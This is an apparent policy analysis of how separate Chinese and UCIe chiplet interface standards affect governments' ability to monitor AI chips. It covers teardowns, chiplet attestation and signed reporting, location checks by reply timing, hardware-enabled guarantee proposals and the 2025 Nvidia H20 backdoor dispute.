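Monitoring can mean finding out what Chinese firms can build, or checking a particular chip's identity, location or use after its sale. Separate standards would probably make it a little harder to find out what Chinese firms can build. They would do only limited damage to checks on individual chips, because neither UCIe nor the Chinese national standard provides the checks that governments want, and several of the more promising methods do not depend on how the dies connect.

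### Working groups and published standards

An engineer in a working group with Chinese firms hears what they propose and, perhaps more usefully, what they object to. A packaging company that keeps asking for wider contact spacing probably has trouble with narrow spacing. US export rules do not stop the engineer from listening, even to a restricted firm.

But US officials can learn little from UCIe's groups about the companies that most worry them. Huawei takes part only through Futurewei, and Cambricon, Biren and SMIC were not on the 2025 member list. The Chinese engineers who attend can choose what to disclose, and few companies tell competitors their defect rates.

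Outsiders can also learn from China's own standards. GB/T 46280 shows that its drafters did not plan for stacked dies, and ACC's sponsors were open about the limits of Chinese factories. If the same engineers had done this work inside a consortium, outsiders might have seen less of it, because drafts and rejected proposals usually stay with the members.

A standard describes what a product may do, which can be far beyond what a factory is able to make. Part 5 of GB/T 46280 covers advanced packages, but it doesn't show how many working ones a Chinese factory makes in a week.

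### Teardowns and the TechInsights listing

Laboratories can get closer to an answer by buying a chip and taking it apart. They photograph the dies and cut through them to measure the transistors and wiring, which often shows whose factory made the dies. Tom's Hardware's *China bans research company that helped unearth Huawei's use of TSMC tech* credits the Canadian firm TechInsights with helping to reveal TSMC's part in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC then faced a possible fine of $1 billion. TechInsights also found that Huawei relied on Samsung and SK hynix. Huawei probably would not have volunteered any of this in a standards meeting.

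In October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights and its subsidiaries on its unreliable entity list, which restricts dealings with foreign organisations that China considers hostile. People and organisations in China may no longer do business with the firm, and the ministry specifically barred them from giving it data or sensitive information. Most of the other companies it listed that day were in defence or aerospace. The ministry accused TechInsights, among others, of helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies.

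Tom's Hardware expects TechInsights to keep examining whatever Chinese products it can get outside China. That should work for phones, which travellers can carry across a border. AI accelerators are harder to obtain, because most go to data centres in China and a Chinese seller now takes a legal risk by supplying one. The listing could therefore limit what outsiders learn more than a change of interface would.

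A public standard does help an analyst to interpret a teardown. In an advanced package, a UCIe block has 64 data wires in each direction. Suppose the photographs show eight such blocks, and the analyst guesses that they run at 32 billion transfers a second:

8 × 64 × 32 × 10⁹ bits/s ≈ 16 × 10¹² bits/s, or about 2 terabytes a second each way

The true figure could be double that or much lower, since UCIe allows several speeds and the wires look the same at all of them. An analyst could try this with a GB/T 46280 chip too, though the contacts might be harder to recognise because the standard's example layouts are optional. A company's private interface would be harder still to recognise. If Chinese designers moved from private interfaces to the national standard, their chips would be easier for outsiders to understand, even though the standard was separate from UCIe.

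### What a UCIe package can report

The management functions in UCIe 2.0 are optional, according to Das Sharma. A package that has them can identify its chiplets and their settings, collect error reports and crash logs, and manage power and heat. One component, the management director, coordinates the others and acts as the root of trust, which means the others rely on the information it provides.

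The reports can leave the package. Version 2.0 defines a bridge to outside interfaces such as PCIe, and Semiconductor Engineering's *From Discovery To High-Speed Delivery* describes bridges that connect to external networks. But this helps a government only if the operator agrees to send it the reports.

Version 3.0 expanded the director's role. The director can load firmware from outside and pass it to the chiplets, so each one does not need its own storage, as Das Sharma explains in *UCIe 3.0 Specification*. Urgent messages can interrupt ordinary traffic and reach the next chiplet within 60 nanoseconds. In an emergency shutdown, an overheating chiplet signals on a shared wire and the power supplies cut off. This is a sensible protection against heat, but a Chinese customer might have difficulty explaining the name to a suspicious regulator.

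Version 4.0 added the main security functions in November 2026. Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State (TRoCs) is meant to let the system verify that its chiplets are working as expected and to protect it from false reports, according to the consortium's announcement on TechPowerUp. Protected management channels guard messages in both directions against unauthorised changes. Such protection normally requires a secret key, because someone who alters a message can also compute a new ordinary checksum to match.

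Even with the common format, suppliers still define much of the state behind the management messages, as BTW Media points out in an article about the versions up to 3.0. Two chiplets could therefore both report accurately and still give an inspector information that is difficult to compare.

### Who receives the reports, and whose keys sign them

In announcing version 4.0, the consortium describes reports that help "the system", which seems to mean the package and whoever runs it. The consortium does not name any outside recipient of the reports or say who issues the keys.

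The best guide to the likely arrangement is an older document, the UCIe Consortium's *Software Manageability & Security* slides (2023). In them, the consortium required an anchor die to start the package securely and to measure and attest the other chiplets. Each of the other chiplets would have a smaller root of trust to manage its own keys, and secret keys could not pass between dies unencrypted.

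The slides also mention SPDM, an existing protocol that shows how such a check can work. The anchor die sends a chiplet a random number. The chiplet computes a short fingerprint of its firmware, then signs the fingerprint and the number with a private key stored inside the chiplet. The anchor checks the signature against a certificate from the chiplet's maker, then compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. An impostor cannot replay an old answer, because the random number changes each time.

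If version 4.0 works similarly, the keys belong to the chiplet makers, and the package maker decides which of them to trust. The US government would have no keys unless a company gave it one or a law required it.

This arrangement protects a company from counterfeit parts. It would not catch a cloud company in Singapore that bought an accelerator legally and shipped it to Shenzhen. Every chiplet would still be genuine and run the expected firmware, so the package would pass its own checks in Shenzhen.

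### What a government check would need

A government may need to guard against the chip's owner, who can take as long as he likes to attack it. The consortium's 2023 slides warn that opening a package exposes the connections between dies, and that interfering with them is much easier when an attacker knows exactly where they are. A published contact layout helps an attacker locate them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the hardware security problems of on-chip checks as severe and unsolved, partly because makers of AI chips do not appear to have leading outside experts attack their designs.

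*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) makes one of the more detailed proposals. It would add a "guarantee processor", inside a tamper-evident enclosure, that monitors an accelerator's work and checks it against agreed rules. Outside experts could inspect the design for backdoors. Changing the rules would require approval from enough of the parties named in advance, so a treaty could prevent either Washington or Beijing from rewriting them alone.

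UCIe 4.0 could supply part of this, such as a protected way to send messages between chiplets and evidence that the chiplets are genuine. The consortium has announced nothing like the enclosure, the jointly approved updates or the rules about what an accelerator may compute.

Petrie and Aarne also estimate that the full system would take between 3.7 and 7.9 years, from the start of a manufacturer's work until accelerators with built-in guarantee hardware displaced the others in frontier AI development. They suggest a faster route through the network interface controller, the component that connects an accelerator to others. A modified controller could monitor the data going in and out without changes to the links between the dies.

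Chiplets can make built-in monitoring hardware easier to leave out. Petrie and Aarne note that putting the guarantee processor on the main chip makes it harder to divert parts before the processor is added. If the processor were a separate chiplet, a smuggler could take compute dies from the factory and have them packaged without it. The compute die could counter this by refusing to start until it received a signed reply from that chiplet, and UCIe's protected messages might be a good way to carry the reply.

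Some research addresses trust between chiplets from different makers. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) spreads authentication over several chiplets, so that a package does not depend on one trusted company. It uses multi-party computation, in which several participants calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs. *SAFE-SiP* (2025) takes a similar approach, which added little area, power or delay in tests on five designs. Both could suit a package with American and Chinese chiplets whose makers did not trust each other. But they are designed to detect fake, substituted or altered chiplets, so an inspector would still need another way to learn where the package was and what it was computing.

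### Whether GB/T 46280 has comparable functions

GB/T 46280 does not appear to have anything comparable to UCIe 4.0's trusted reporting. None of its five parts is devoted to management or security, and its checksums and error correction deal only with accidental errors.

The HiPi Alliance's planned standards on testing could eventually include some kind of health report. A Chinese chipmaker could also add signed reports of its own design, but outsiders would then need a different system for each maker, which a common standard is supposed to prevent.

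### One method for chips from both countries

The argument for a shared interface is that inspectors could use the same commands and test equipment on American and Chinese chips. Experts from both countries could study the same specification, and a flaw that one side found would matter to both. Chinese companies can also help write the relevant parts of UCIe through its working group on manageability and security.

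This is a reasonable argument, but a shared standard would not guarantee that all chips report the same information. The Chinese test standard for graphics processors is based on UCIe 2.0, which has optional management functions and no trusted reporting. A Chinese processor could therefore pass those tests without being able to provide useful information to an inspector.

Separate interfaces would not rule out a common monitoring method. A signed report is data, so a GB/T 46280 link could probably carry one through its custom-protocol option, as UCIe could in streaming mode. Engineers would have to examine two designs for weaknesses, which would add expense, and attackers would have more places to look. Still, if governments had already agreed on what data a chip must report and who holds the keys, different interfaces would probably not stop them.

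### The H20 dispute

The main objection to the argument for a shared interface is that China might abandon a standard if it thought the reporting functions served the US government. China's dispute with Nvidia in 2025 makes this plausible. Nvidia had designed the H20 as a weaker AI chip that it could sell in China. The US government began requiring licences for it in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume.

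On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The regulator has not published technical evidence of either, but Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the chip.

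China also had a commercial reason to complain, because it wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. It is hard to know how much of its concern was sincere. But proposals in Washington were enough to give Beijing grounds for an investigation, even though no US law required tracking functions in the H20.

### Proposals for location checks

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the best-known proposal, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. Under the act, controlled AI chips could not be exported without a way to verify their location, and companies would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location checks. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. Congress does not appear to have passed the act as of December 2026.

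A location check can work by timing a reply. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, because the signal had to go both ways. The chip therefore can't be in southern China, which is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer.

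The check fails if someone can copy the chip's private key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says an ordinary serial number is not secure enough and rates secure chip identities as highly feasible within one to three years. In a package of several dies, the reply proves only the location of the die that holds the key. The key should therefore be on the compute die, the part most worth smuggling, and the check then needs nothing from UCIe or GB/T 46280.

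Some proposals go much further than checking a chip's location. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the countries that produce the latest AI chips could require "remote enforcement", in which a chip needs a regularly renewed certificate from another party. Without one, a diverted chip would stop being useful. This might work well against smuggling, but it is close to what the Chinese regulator accused Nvidia of building.

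### Would China leave UCIe over this?

If the United States tried to put remote enforcement into UCIe, Chinese companies would have an obvious reason to leave, and they could switch to GB/T 46280. UCIe's present functions give them a much weaker reason, because those functions serve the package's operator and a Chinese package maker could presumably use Chinese keys.

So far, the H20 dispute does not seem to have driven Chinese companies away from UCIe. The test standard based on UCIe 2.0 took effect seven months after the regulator summoned Nvidia. But most of the drafting may predate the dispute, and version 4.0 is too recent to have drawn much response in China.

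The UCIe consortium could reduce suspicion by stating who issues the keys, which messages can leave a package, and whether the operator can turn them off. Those statements would be less reassuring if US policy changed, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that US reporting requirements for chip exports may become much more intrusive. A location check doesn't need the die-to-die interface, so the US government would do better to keep any such requirement out of UCIe.

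### Monitoring from outside the package

Inspectors can also learn a lot without querying the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight sets of proposals for enforcing international AI agreements. Many include inspectors, cameras, or measurements of power use and network traffic. Some of these methods might work on chips with no built-in security, though they may not cover every case. They would work much the same on a UCIe package, a GB/T 46280 package or a single large die.

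Finding the chips is a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them but located the facilities of only 15%. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, so a fuller search would find more. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

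Koopmanschap and Barten favour tracking each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. They think this is feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging of AI accelerators, and three firms make high-bandwidth memory. Separate standards could weaken this tracking if they helped Chinese packaging companies grow, since more accelerators would then pass through factories that only China could open to inspectors. But those companies are already growing for other reasons.
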